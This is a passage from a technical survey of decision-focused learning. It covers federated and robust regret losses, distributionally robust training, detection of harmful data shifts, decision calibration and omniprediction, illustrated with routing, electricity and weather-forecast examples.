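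Compared with local models, the shared model reduced regret by 8.2% on average but raised it by 21.2% in the worst-affected zone. With the interpolation rule, the average reduction was 10.0% and the largest increase was 5.8%.

The results for individual zones suggest that the rule gave the shared model too little weight. In five zones it gave that model almost none, yet in four of them the shared model had lower regret in the test, though in one the difference was negligible. In the PEPCO zone, for example, regret was 67.0 with the local model and 59.3 with the shared one. Validation data from the first half of the year may have been a poor guide to the second half.

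Every buyer has to purchase a fixed number of hours, so adding 10 dollars to every hourly price never changes a decision. Even a perfect result here would therefore not make the outputs readable as prices, and adding more zones of the same kind would not help. The price level would matter if a buyer could instead use a battery or a generator with a known cost.

### Smoothing the shared loss

*FedRSPO+* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Wang, 2026) aims to remove the abrupt changes that make SPO+ difficult to share. Its loss adds a quadratic term, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, to the optimization problem. The best decision is then the point of the feasible region closest to $-c/\mu$, so two clients with the same region make decisions that differ by at most $\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert/\mu$. In the two-client example with $\mu = 1$, both clients buy about half a unit of each good. The resulting bounds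 on the difference in loss shrink to zero as the clients become alike, whatever the shape of the region.

Smoothing also changes the problem, since a real client should buy only the cheaper good. Training therefore has two phases. The clients first train a shared model with a fixed $\mu$. Each client then continues training on its own data while $\mu$ falls, until the smoothed decisions cost nearly as little as the real ones.

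The method reduced regret considerably in a simulated knapsack problem, but differences between the clients' problems were not the main reason. When all clients had the same kind of problem and data, the shared SPO+ model had 9.7% regret before any local training, compared with 2.3% for the smoothed loss. An SPO+ model trained on all the data in one place had only 0.3%, and SPO+ models trained by each client alone had 2.4%. The federated procedure must therefore have caused most of the shared SPO+ model's regret here. It ran for only ten rounds, with 40% of the clients taking part in each.

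The results on the electricity data were similar. The full method had an average regret of 60.7 dollars, against 81.7 for shared SPO+ training. When Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues gave all buyers the same demand, this gap narrowed by 5% to 24%, depending on the demand, so different constraints seem to explain only a modest part of the gap. With all the data in one place, decision training with SPO+ had almost no advantage over accuracy training (69.4 dollars against 70.3).

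Their Warcraft test comes closest to training on a sample of constraints. Each of 44 clients had to cross the map between a different pair of opposite border cells. The shared model had 6.0% regret when trained with SPO+, 7.5% with the smoothed loss and 14.8% when trained for accuracy. Local training lowered these to 1.9%, 2.6% and 7.2%. The smoothed loss did slightly worse than SPO+, probably because its quadratic term favors splitting a trip over several paths. The clients also had different terrain costs, so the large benefit of local training doesn't show how well one set of predictions could work for all 44 trips.

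### Keeping the predictions common to all problems

Training on varied problems restores the meaning of predictions only if the same prediction has to work in every problem. Separate final layers weaken this benefit because each layer can learn its own scale and hidden shifts. Further training on one problem after the shared phase also weakens it, because the decision loss then comes from that problem alone.

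The same objection applies to another possible design, in which the predictor receives the constraints as an input. It could then output $(1, 3, 2)$ when all routes are open and $(1, 3, 5)$ when A is closed, and have no regret in either case. But closing A does not change how long C takes, at least if the extra traffic is negligible. An accurate predictor would ignore the closure. This design could reduce regret on the problems in training, but it would remove the pressure that makes the numbers consistent. It seems to be untested. (Predicting unknown constraints, as in the feasibility-aware method of Mandi and colleagues, is a different task.)

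A company that needs readable outputs should therefore train one predictor with one output per road for all trips. It can also keep a separate, specialized model for an important trip.

### Results on new problems

Low regret on many training problems is good evidence of low regret only on those problems. The tests on routing, Warcraft maps and the 19 zones all used new data but kept the original problems. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* did test new constraints, but on models that had each trained on only one problem.

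Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues trained the smoothed model on 18 of the 19 electricity zones and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each zone. Without any data from the new zone, the shared model had an average regret of 73.6 dollars. A local model trained on 3 days of data from that zone had an average regret of 168.5 dollars, and one trained on 60 days had 153.9. Training the shared model further on the 60 days of data lowered its regret only to 72.2. A local model trained on about six months of data did better than both versions of the shared model, with a regret of 61.5.

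This is strong evidence that a shared model can help a newcomer with little data, but weaker evidence about new constraints. Demand had only five possible levels, so at least 15 of the 19 zones shared their demand level with another zone. The comparison also did not include an accuracy-trained model, which might have transferred just as well. No published experiment seems to have trained a predictor on a sample of constraints and compared it with an accuracy-trained one on a kind of constraint left out of training.

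### Choosing, weighting and holding out problems

Training problems are most useful when they expose different errors. Before training, a company can list the differences between pairs of feasible decisions in its training problems and do the same for a problem it may face later. If a difference in the new problem is not a linear combination of the training differences, some prediction error goes undetected in training but affects the new decision. In the grid, trips in the second direction expose errors that trips in the first never can, so a few trips in new directions are more useful than many similar ones. Passing this check doesn't guarantee low regret, because the predictions may still put decisions in the wrong order.

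Research on learning rewards from expert behavior uses a similar measure. When two experts act in environments with different dynamics, some changes to the reward can't be detected from the first expert's behavior, and some can't be detected from the second's. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the angles between these two sets of changes. The smallest angle is always zero, and the learned reward transfers better to a new environment when the second smallest is larger. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such angles to construct sets of environments for its experiments.

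Two problems can also have similar data but require different decisions. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two source datasets are equally far from a target by an ordinary measure. A model trained on one has zero regret on the target, while a model trained on the other has a regret of nearly 4. The paper's alternative measure also compares how good decisions from one dataset would be in the other. On Warcraft maps, it was much better at predicting which of 30 source datasets would help most. However, the best version used weights chosen after the transfer results were known, and the tests varied the costs more than the constraints.

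A practical sample for the delivery company would contain its common trips, some trips in unusual directions, likely road closures, and invented problems with known tolls or train times. Solving all of them for every training case would be slow, so the company can draw one problem at random for each case. This requires only one solve per case and gives the same gradient on average.

The right weights depend on what the company wants. If it measures all regret in minutes, weighting each problem by how often it occurs makes the total equal to the expected minutes lost per trip. Rare but important problems, such as a bridge closure, may need a higher weight. GradNorm gives problems a similar influence on training regardless of how often they occur, so it is more suitable when the losses have different units or one problem dominates the updates. Either way, the company should monitor regret on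 each problem separately, because average regret can fall while regret on one problem rises sharply.

To test the predictor on new problems, the company should set some aside before training. Leaving out random trips makes the test too easy if nearly identical trips remain, so it is better to leave out a whole group, such as all trips to one district or all closures along one river. The test days should also be absent from the training data, because otherwise the model may have learned their costs from other trips. The company can then compare the regret of the shared model with that of a two-stage model, on both the old problems and the new ones. If the shared model is better only on the old problems, the company should use the two-stage model for the new ones.

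## Training against shifted data and noisy labels

Training on several problems varies the constraints but takes the recorded costs as given. Those costs may be noisy, and the traffic that produced them may change. Papers use "robust" for coping with noisy costs, changed traffic or new constraints, although these need different methods.

| What goes wrong | Example for the driver | Methods that address it |
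|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observed costs | An accident made route A take 25 minutes on the recorded morning | Averaging over similar cases, giving suspect cases less weight |
| Shift in the features and costs | A new housing estate makes busy mornings more common | Training on a worst-case distribution, monitoring for harmful shifts |
| Changed constraints | Route A closes | Accurate predictions, training on several problems |

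### Regret on a single morning

Training data usually contain one recorded cost vector for each set of features. Regret then compares the driver's decision with the best one in hindsight, which may differ from the best one on average. Suppose route A always takes 12 minutes, while B takes 9 or 17 with equal probability, and the features don't predict which. The driver should always take A, since B averages 13 minutes. But B is quicker on half the recorded mornings, and a flexible model can memorize which ones and reach zero regret in training. If it picks B at random on half of all new mornings, her trips take half a minute longer on average than if she always took A.

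With unlimited data this problem disappears, because the predictor that minimizes average regret also makes the best decisions on average. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, accept this but argue that regret is a poor guide when data are scarce or noisy. A small change in the costs can change the best decision completely, and options with variable costs are more often best in hindsight than steady options with the same average. For example, if one constant route and three variable ones have the same average time, the constant route is quickest only when the other three are all slower than average. With independent, symmetric variation, this happens on 12.5% of mornings, while each variable route is quickest on about 29%.

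These frequencies alone don't prove that training ends up favoring variable routes. An SPO+ update lowers one decision's predicted cost and raises another's. When costs are symmetric and the predictions are right, the two effects balance. The argument about scarce data is stronger.

### Three robust regret losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that change which decision counts as the right one:

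- The robust-optimization loss uses the decision with the lowest worst-case cost, assuming that each recorded cost may be off by up to 50%, within a limit on the total error.
- The top-k loss averages over the ten best decisions for the recorded costs.
- The nearest-neighbor loss averages regret over the ten training cases with the most similar features, after moving each neighbor's costs halfway toward those of the case itself.

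The robust-optimization and top-k losses change only the benchmark decision, whose objective value does not depend on the prediction, so they would make no difference if a model could train on regret directly. They help because the SPO+ and PFYL updates contain the benchmark decision. The top-k and nearest-neighbor losses need extra solves before training, and the robust-optimization loss may need slower ones, but none of the three adds solves during training.

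The table shows percentage regret for linear models on a 10-by-10 road grid. "High" noise multiplies each cost by a random factor between 0 and 2.

| Training cases | Noise | Squared error | SPO+ | Robust optimization | Top-k | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | High | 67.0 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| 1,000 | None | 13.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
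| 1,000 | High | 53.2 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 46.1 | 44.3 |

On this problem and a tour of 20 stops, the robust losses did significantly better than ordinary regret in 24 of 36 comparisons with 100 training cases, and never significantly worse. With 1,000 cases, they did better in 13 and worse in 4. The nearest-neighbor loss helped most. On the tour with 100 very noisy cases, it lowered PFYL's regret from 38.9% to 29.4%. The test outcomes are also noisy, so even a perfect forecast of the average costs would have considerable regret in the "high" rows.

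Schutte and colleagues measured only regret, but these losses cannot remove a shift in the outputs along the equality constraints, because each SPO+ update still follows the difference between two feasible decisions, or averages of them.

### Giving suspect records less weight

Some records are wrong, for example because of a faulty GPS unit. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, assume that the company also has a small set of clean cases, too few to train on alone. Their method first fits an ordinary predictor to all the data. For each clean case, it finds an alternative that is close to replacing the chosen decision, and estimates how each training record affects the predicted gap between the two. It gives more weight to records that widen the gap where the chosen decision is right or narrow it where that decision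 is wrong. It then refits the predictor and repeats these steps, five times in the experiments. This reduced regret on random linear programs and shortest-path problems.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyze, the predictor minimizes weighted squared error, so its outputs stay in the units of the quantity it predicts. But a record's weight depends partly on its observed cost. As with LODL's weights, this can move a prediction away from the mean even when the model is flexible.

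### Attacks on the features

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested ten decision-focused methods and two-stage training against an attacker who knows the model. The attacker moves every feature by 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15 in whichever direction raises a loss, which is either the prediction error or the method's own stand-in for regret.

Farhat hypothesizes that a model is harder to break if it finds good decisions while keeping its outputs near the true values. On Warcraft maps and a portfolio problem, prediction errors were low and decisions held up well whether the attacker targeted predictions or decisions. On the maps, the method with the largest prediction error was also the most affected. Errors were much larger in a knapsack problem built from Irish electricity prices. There, the models with the lowest initial regret held up best against attacks on predictions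 but worst against attacks on decisions.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Farhat does not calculate a correlation, and comparing errors between problems is misleading because portfolio returns are around 0.1 while map costs go up to 9.2. The decision attack also depends on each method's own gradients, so a method with uninformative gradients may look robust only because the attack on it was poor. In the knapsack problem with a capacity of 120, none of the four methods with the steadiest decisions was among the four with the steadiest predictions.

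An attack changes a model's decision only if it moves the predicted gap between two decisions far enough to reverse it. Closeness to the true values can't be what prevents this, because the objectives in these problems are all linear. Multiplying an accurate model's outputs by 100 takes them far from the true values but changes none of its decisions, with or without an attack. If predictions stay accurate under attack, the error-times-diameter bound does guarantee low regret, but accuracy on the original features doesn't ensure accuracy under attack.

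### Training for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust training prepares a predictor for data unlike those it has seen. It minimizes the expected cost under the worst distribution $P$ in an allowed set $\mathcal B$ around the training data:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal B} \ \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w^*(\hat c_\theta(x)), c)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $f$ is the true cost of the decision. If KL divergence defines the set, $P$ can only reweight the recorded cases, so the set contains no new kinds of morning. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another, allows new cases, but the resulting problem is hard to solve and approximate solutions may be too cautious. Liu also warns that this distance is not directly suited to decision problems. If every travel time doubles, for example, the distance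 is large but the best route stays the same.

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates cases by gradually turning random noise into realistic data. The allowed set contains the distributions that this model can generate while still fitting the real data well enough. Training alternates between teaching the diffusion model to generate cases on which the current predictor leads to poor decisions and training the predictor on those cases.

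Their test is about setting computing capacity for a service that runs large language models. A predictor forecasts the workload in 28 consecutive periods, and the operator uses the forecast to set capacity. Wen and colleagues trained on 751 sequences from conversations in 2023 and tested on seven datasets. The table gives regret as a percentage for four of the datasets, and the average and worst results over all seven.

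| Test data | Wasserstein distance from training data | 3D-Learning | KL set | Wasserstein set | Plain decision training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.0001 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Conversations, 2024 | 0.096 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Code, 2024 | 0.101 | 27.8 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| Code, 2023 | 0.146 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Average of seven | | 16.4 | 26.1 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
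| Worst of seven | | 31.4 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 68.3 |

The two datasets from 2024 are about equally far from the training data, but plain decision training had six times as much regret on code as on conversations. This supports Liu's warning. 3D-Learning also more than halved regret on the 2023 conversations, which had practically no shift, so some of its advantage probably comes from less overfitting.

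The decision loss contributed little. Wen and colleagues also ran the same procedure with squared error instead, and the decision-focused version was only 6.1% better on average. It was slightly worse on three of the seven datasets, including the one with the largest shift. A company that wants readable forecasts could therefore use squared error and lose little. However, the model would learn the average workload in the generated cases, which may differ from the real average, so the company would still need to check the model's calibration on real data.

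### Predicting a distribution

Even if the data don't shift, a decision that is good on average may occasionally turn out very badly. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk by predicting a distribution of costs. Its generative model, a normalizing flow, transforms simple random numbers into many realistic cost vectors for the given features. The solver then minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

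The training loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a weighted decision loss. The negative log-likelihood is low when the model gives high probability to the costs that occurred. Each situation has only one recorded outcome, so a separate model, fitted to the data and then frozen, supplies the distribution used to estimate regret.

Wang and colleagues compared methods by average regret on problems with very noisy costs. On shortest paths of degree 8, Gen-DFL had 13.4% regret, compared with 39.8% for the best alternative, 45.8% for two-stage training and 81.8% for SPO+. On portfolios of degree 8, it had 3.6%, against 7.0% for SPO+. It did slightly worse than the best alternative in one of four knapsack settings and in allocating hospital beds. For the hospital data and an electricity scheduling problem, the scores come from a fitted model of the costs, not from the recorded costs alone.

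Gen-DFL's portfolio gain probably comes from estimating the mean return better, not from predicting a distribution. The portfolio objective is linear in the uncertain returns, so the best decision on average depends only on their mean. Gen-DFL perhaps estimated that mean better because its model is more flexible or because the likelihood term reduced overfitting.

Gen-DFL's outputs can still be read as predictions with more justification than outputs trained with the robust regret losses. Its likelihood term, like the squared error in a hybrid loss, penalizes outputs on the wrong scale even when they lead to the right decision. A good distribution would also be useful when penalties change, as in the example of the shop that needed more than an estimate of average demand. But the decision loss compares decisions under the generated costs, so it can favor distorted gaps between those costs,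 and the main results report regret rather than calibration.

### When avoiding large regrets requires a wrong forecast

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) keeps point predictions but trains the predictor to reduce the largest regrets. Its method, RESTRO, gives more weight to training cases with a high decision loss. RESTRO substantially reduced the largest regrets in problems where some decisions are more likely than others to turn out very badly.

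One of their examples shows how this goal differs from avoiding high costs. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes on nine mornings in ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. In the worst 10% of cases, A takes 30 minutes and B takes 40, so A is better by Gen-DFL's criterion. But A's regret reaches 25 minutes when the tunnel is open, while B's is never more than 10, so B is better by RESTRO's criterion.

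B takes 36.5 minutes on average. If the features don't reveal whether the tunnel is open, a point predictor can make the solver choose B only by predicting a lower time for B than for A. Accurate forecasts of 30 minutes for A and 36.5 for B lead to the wrong choice by this criterion. Under ordinary regret, an unrestricted model could be accurate without making worse decisions, but here accuracy and good decisions would conflict even with unlimited data and a perfect model class.

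### Detecting a harmful shift

A company also needs to know when the data have changed enough to justify a new decision. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose a test called RADAR for a fixed decision, such as a map of police zones. It works in three steps:

1. Infer the planner's unknown priorities from the original decision and the data available at the time.
2. Use half of the new data to find the best decision under those priorities.
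3. Compare the costs of the old and new decisions on the other half. Raise an alarm if the average saving exceeds a set tolerance by more than chance would explain.

The tests included a capacity-allocation problem built from images of clothing. Under the largest harmless shift, RADAR raised a false alarm in 6% of runs, while a standard test for any change in the data did so in 100%. Under a harmful shift that barely changed the cost of the old allocation, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of runs, compared with 4% for a test for rising costs. When that shift was a third as large, RADAR detected it in only 14% of runs, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

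Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, whereas a standard test raised one at every check. The city's new plan later reduced workload imbalance by 43%, which supports the alarm but doesn't confirm its date.

A delivery company that knows its own objective can skip the first step. It can retrain its predictor on half of the recent data, then use the other half to compare how well the old and new predictors' decisions meet that objective. But this test checks only decisions. If every travel time doubles, the old predictor still picks the best routes, so the test doesn't detect the change, even though the travel times a dispatcher quotes from it are now too low by half. Anyone who reads the predictions needs to monitor their calibration separately.

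### Why new constraints remain a separate problem

Changing the cost data can't reveal every prediction error that a feasible region hides. In linear problems, multiplying the predicted costs by a positive constant, or adding a linear combination of the equality constraints' coefficient vectors to them, has no effect on regret whatever the true costs are. Averaging the true costs, reweighting them or choosing the worst ones therefore doesn't reveal these errors.

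Shifted data can expose some other errors. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ puts B and C in the wrong order, which doesn't matter while A is quickest. If the generated data include mornings when A is jammed, the model has to learn which of B and C is quicker then. This might help if A closes, but on ordinary mornings the decision loss still doesn't depend on the predicted order of B and C.

No published experiment seems to have trained a predictor with one of these methods and then compared it with an accuracy-trained model under new constraints. Schutte and colleagues called changes to the data or the problem at test time "not well-studied", and *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) still describes the literature as mainly about learning under a fixed distribution. The constraint-shift tests in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* included none of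 these robust methods. A good first experiment would use the grid, training with the nearest-neighbor loss on noisy trips in one direction and testing in the other. It should report the slopes and intercepts of the predictions as well as regret, to show whether any improvement came from more accurate costs.

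## Guaranteeing one predictor for many decision makers

The methods so far work only if whoever trains the predictor knows which decisions it will be used for. A weather service or a maker of diagnostic software usually doesn't. Such a provider could aim for full calibration, which lets any user whose loss is linear in the outcome treat the predictions as true. But when predictions are vectors, checking calibration means comparing each predicted vector with the average outcome when it was predicted, and the number of different vectors can grow exponentially with their length. It is easier to make predictions accurate only in the ways that a whole class of decisions requires.

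### Decision calibration

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) define a condition of this kind for models that predict probabilities. Let $p(x)$ be the prediction, $\ell(y, a)$ the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $\delta$ a rule that picks an action from the prediction. The predictor is decision calibrated for a class of losses if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y, \delta(p(x)))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \delta(p(x)))]$$

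for every loss in the class and every rule that is optimal for some loss in the class. Here $y$ is the real outcome and $\hat y$ is an imaginary one, drawn from the predicted probabilities.

A user can compute the left side before any outcome is known, so she knows what her average loss will be if she acts on the predictions. Her own rule has the lowest loss if the predicted probabilities are true. Since the two sides are equal for every rule in the class, no other rule in the class would give her a lower real loss.

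Suppose two drivers choose each morning between a bridge and a detour. A jam on the bridge costs either driver 60 minutes. The detour costs the first driver 30 minutes and the second 15, so the first takes it when the predicted chance of a jam is above 50%, and the second when it is above 25%. Three kinds of morning are equally common:

| Predicted chance | True chance | First driver | Expected and actual delay | Second driver | Expected and actual delay |
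|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Bridge | 6, 18 | Bridge | 6, 18 |
| 30% | 10% | Bridge | 18, 6 | Detour | 15, 15 |
| 80% | 80% | Detour | 30, 30 | Detour | 15, 15 |
| Average | | | 18, 18 | | 12, 16 |

The predictor is decision calibrated for the first driver because both errors fall on mornings when she takes the bridge anyway, and they cancel. The second driver expects to lose 12 minutes but loses 16. She would lose only 15 if she ignored the forecast and always took the detour.

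Decision calibration for every possible loss is the same as full calibration, but most users choose among a few actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that for all losses with at most $K$ actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with $K$ and the number of outcome classes.

Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration does not make a predictor informative. A predictor that forecasts the true average of 40% every morning is decision calibrated for both drivers, but the first driver then always takes the bridge, and her average delay rises from 18 to 24 minutes.

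### Correcting an existing predictor

For this reason, the correction algorithm of Zhao and colleagues starts from a trained model and tries to preserve its accuracy:

1. Consider the ways in which a user with $K$ actions could divide up the predictions, one part for each action. Find the division with the largest average errors within its parts.
2. In each part, add the average error (outcome minus prediction) to every prediction.
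3. Repeat until no division has a total error above a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

For the two drivers, the worst division separates the 10% forecasts from the rest. The first step raises those forecasts by 20 points, to 30%, and lowers the others by 10 points, to 20% and 70%. The second driver now takes the better route every morning and loses 12 minutes on average. Both drivers still expect to lose 2 minutes more than they do, but later steps reduce this error.

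Removing an average error always lowers the squared error. Here, the squared error measured against the true chances falls to a quarter of its original value. The algorithm takes at most on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ steps. With limited data, though, the squared error on new cases may rise slightly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for seven skin conditions, with a hospital that had to decide whether to treat. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss it expected before the correction, but the two almost matched afterwards. With 500 random loss functions and three actions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain was a more accurate estimate of their loss. The method also helped with 1,000 image classes, but it helped less and overfitted more easily.

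The same idea can repair some decision-trained predictors. In the earlier example with two routes and three traffic levels, the model predicted 0, 1 and 2 minutes for A and 1.5 for B, and correcting each route separately brought back the wrong choice at level 1. It works better to correct the predictions separately for each decision. When the solver picks A, we add 9 minutes to A and 10.5 to B. When it picks B, we add 18 and 10.5. The predictions become 9, 10 and 20 minutes for A and 12 for B. Every decision stays right, and the mean squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for the least-squares lines.

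This is not safe in general, because a badly scaled output can still end up on the wrong side of a boundary after the correction. It also needs enough cases for each decision, and even the small road grid has 70 routes. A real network has far too many routes for this.

### Competing with the best model for every loss

Omniprediction adds a standard for how good the decisions must be. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced the idea of a single predictor that competes with a class $H$ of models, such as all linear ones, on every loss in a family. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the condition is

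$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)] \le \min_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y)] + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every loss } \ell \text{ in the family.}$$

Each user applies the simple function $k_\ell$, which needs no data and picks the action that would be best if $p(x)$ were the true probability. The model $h$ on the right can differ for each loss, but $p$ must stay the same.

Recalibrating one good model is not enough to serve every decision maker. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the chance of a positive outcome is $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$. A user who should act when the chance is above 50% needs to separate cases along the line $x_2 = x_1$, while a user whose threshold is 20% needs the line $x_2 = 4x_1$. A linear score that suits the first user gives the same value to cases that the second must treat differently, and no relabeling of the values can separate them.

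Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) give a short argument in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* for why omnipredictors can exist without perfect knowledge. Suppose that replacing the real outcomes with imaginary ones drawn from the predicted probabilities changes the average loss by at most $\varepsilon$, both for users who act on the predictions and for every model in $H$. With the imaginary outcomes, acting on the predictions is optimal, so no model in $H$ has a lower average loss. Switching back to the real outcomes changes each average loss by at most $\varepsilon$, so no model in $H$ can do better than acting on the predictions by more than $2\varepsilon$.

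The comparison class keeps the amount of data needed manageable. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that without one, the task amounts to learning the true probabilities. If we know only that these probabilities vary smoothly with ten features, halving the average error of the estimates can take about 4,000 times as much data. When the predictor only has to compete with a class of limited complexity, halving the error takes about four times as much data.

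Suppose $H$ contains the linear models that a company would otherwise train on regret. An omnipredictor then does almost as well as the best of them on the original decision, and almost as well as a separately trained model on every other loss in the family. However, it is more complicated than those linear models, because an omnipredictor usually can't be a member of $H$.

### Budgets and quotas

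This case-by-case processing fails when a constraint applies to the whole population. Suppose a clinic can call only 10% of its patients. Even if it knows that a patient's true risk is 30%, it can't decide whether to call that patient until it knows how many others have a higher risk.

*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the user process all the predictions together. She solves the constrained problem as if the real patients' outcomes occurred with the predicted probabilities. With a suitable predictor, the resulting plan approximately satisfies the constraints in reality, and its loss is close to that of the best plan in the comparison class that satisfies them.

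The loss, the budget and the constraints can all be chosen after training. But the developer must know in advance which groups the constraints will refer to, because the predictor has to be accurate on average within each group. For example, a predictor might give every patient a 20% risk when the true risk is 10% in one district and 30% in another of equal size. It is calibrated overall, but if a rule later allows at most 80 unnecessary calls per district, the clinic will think it can call 100 people in each, and about 90 of the calls in the first district will be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues give counterexamples showing that accuracy over the whole population cannot replace accuracy within the groups.

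A closed road is an easier change because it removes an option from each driver separately. This only creates another loss, which the family may already contain. A limited number of vans shared among many trips instead constrains the whole population.

Some constraints apply to each action and depend on the uncertain outcome. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) studies this problem for forecasts that arrive one after another. Each user discards every action that would violate a constraint if the forecast were true, then takes the best remaining one. Like the earlier 15-minute limit on trips, this rule requires forecasts in real units.

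### What the guarantees cost

Early constructions needed far more data than ordinary training. For binary outcomes, Okoroafor and colleagues prove that competing on a very broad family of losses takes almost no more data than minimizing a single loss, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for an earlier method.

Their predictor is randomized, so two patients with identical records could receive different predictions. Drawing a prediction once for each record and reusing it can break calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and one always positive. For the negative kind, a predictor outputs 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the positive kind, it outputs 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor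 is perfectly calibrated, but if one of the two outputs is fixed for each kind, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solve the problem by restricting the random predictions for each case to a range around its observed average outcome. The range is narrow for common cases and wide for rare ones, so fixing the random choices does little harm. The resulting deterministic omnipredictor needs about as little data as the randomized one. They do the same for multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups and was the original route to omniprediction. Halving the multicalibration error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for omniprediction.

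The guarantee requires much more data when there are more than two outcome classes. The method in Hu, Tian and Yang's *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{k+1}$ cases for $k$ classes, so with five classes, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. They note that exponential growth in $k$ is unavoidable for methods that rely on calibration, as theirs does. Computation can also be a problem, because some algorithms must repeatedly find the best threshold rule in the comparison class, which is NP-hard even for linear models. Hu, Tian and Yang avoid this step for a standard family of linear models.

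Losses that are nonlinear in the outcome raise another difficulty. For example, an investor may mind one large loss more than several small ones. A common solution is to describe the outcome by $m$ derived quantities in which the loss is linear, but $m$ can be huge or infinite. Tang and colleagues prove that checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ cases if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss. If users instead choose at random, with each action's probability falling smoothly as its predicted loss rises, a tiny change in the prediction causes only a tiny change in behavior, and the amount of data needed no longer depends on $m$.

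There are still few tests on real data. Gibbs and Tibshirani combined the forecasts of 43 entrants in a retail competition to predict whether a Walmart store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. An older, calibration-based method did worse than the best single forecaster. Two newer methods had lower errors than the older one, though one needed more training data than the other to do so.

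### Checking calibration from a sample

One way to check such a guarantee is to use calibration decision loss, a measure Hu and Wu introduced. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain on average by consistently replacing some of her actions with others. It is zero only if the predictor is calibrated. The second driver gains 1 minute by replacing the bridge with the detour. Dividing by the 60 minutes of a jam scales her payoffs to between 0 and 1, so this predictor's calibration decision loss is at least 1/60.

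No sample is large enough to estimate it reliably. If every prediction in the sample is different, some user could have matched each outcome perfectly in hindsight, so even a calibrated predictor looks bad. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the sample value stays above 1/9 however much data the user collects, although the true value is zero.

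A proposed measure called SCDL first rounds the predictions to a grid so that many cases share the same one. A coarse grid adds rounding error and a fine one adds noise, so SCDL uses the grid on which the rounding error roughly matches the measured miscalibration. Reducing its estimation error to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times for the usual measure based on bins. If users round the predictions in the same way before they act, they could gain at most four times SCDL by replacing their actions. The method covers only binary outcomes.

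### Weather forecasts ranked by score and by cost

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares two weather models on decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. The models were IFS ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European weather center ECMWF, and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each made 50 forecasts at a time for Europe in 2021. The two predicted temperature 15 days ahead about equally well, by a standard score for probabilistic forecasts.

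Their value for frost protection differed much more. Using ArchesWeatherGen lowered costs by up to 15% for crops that die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for crops that mild cold can kill. A general score averages over many temperature thresholds, so a model's advantage at one threshold can cancel its weakness at another. For wind power, where the decisions depended on the whole range of wind speeds, the two models led to similar costs.

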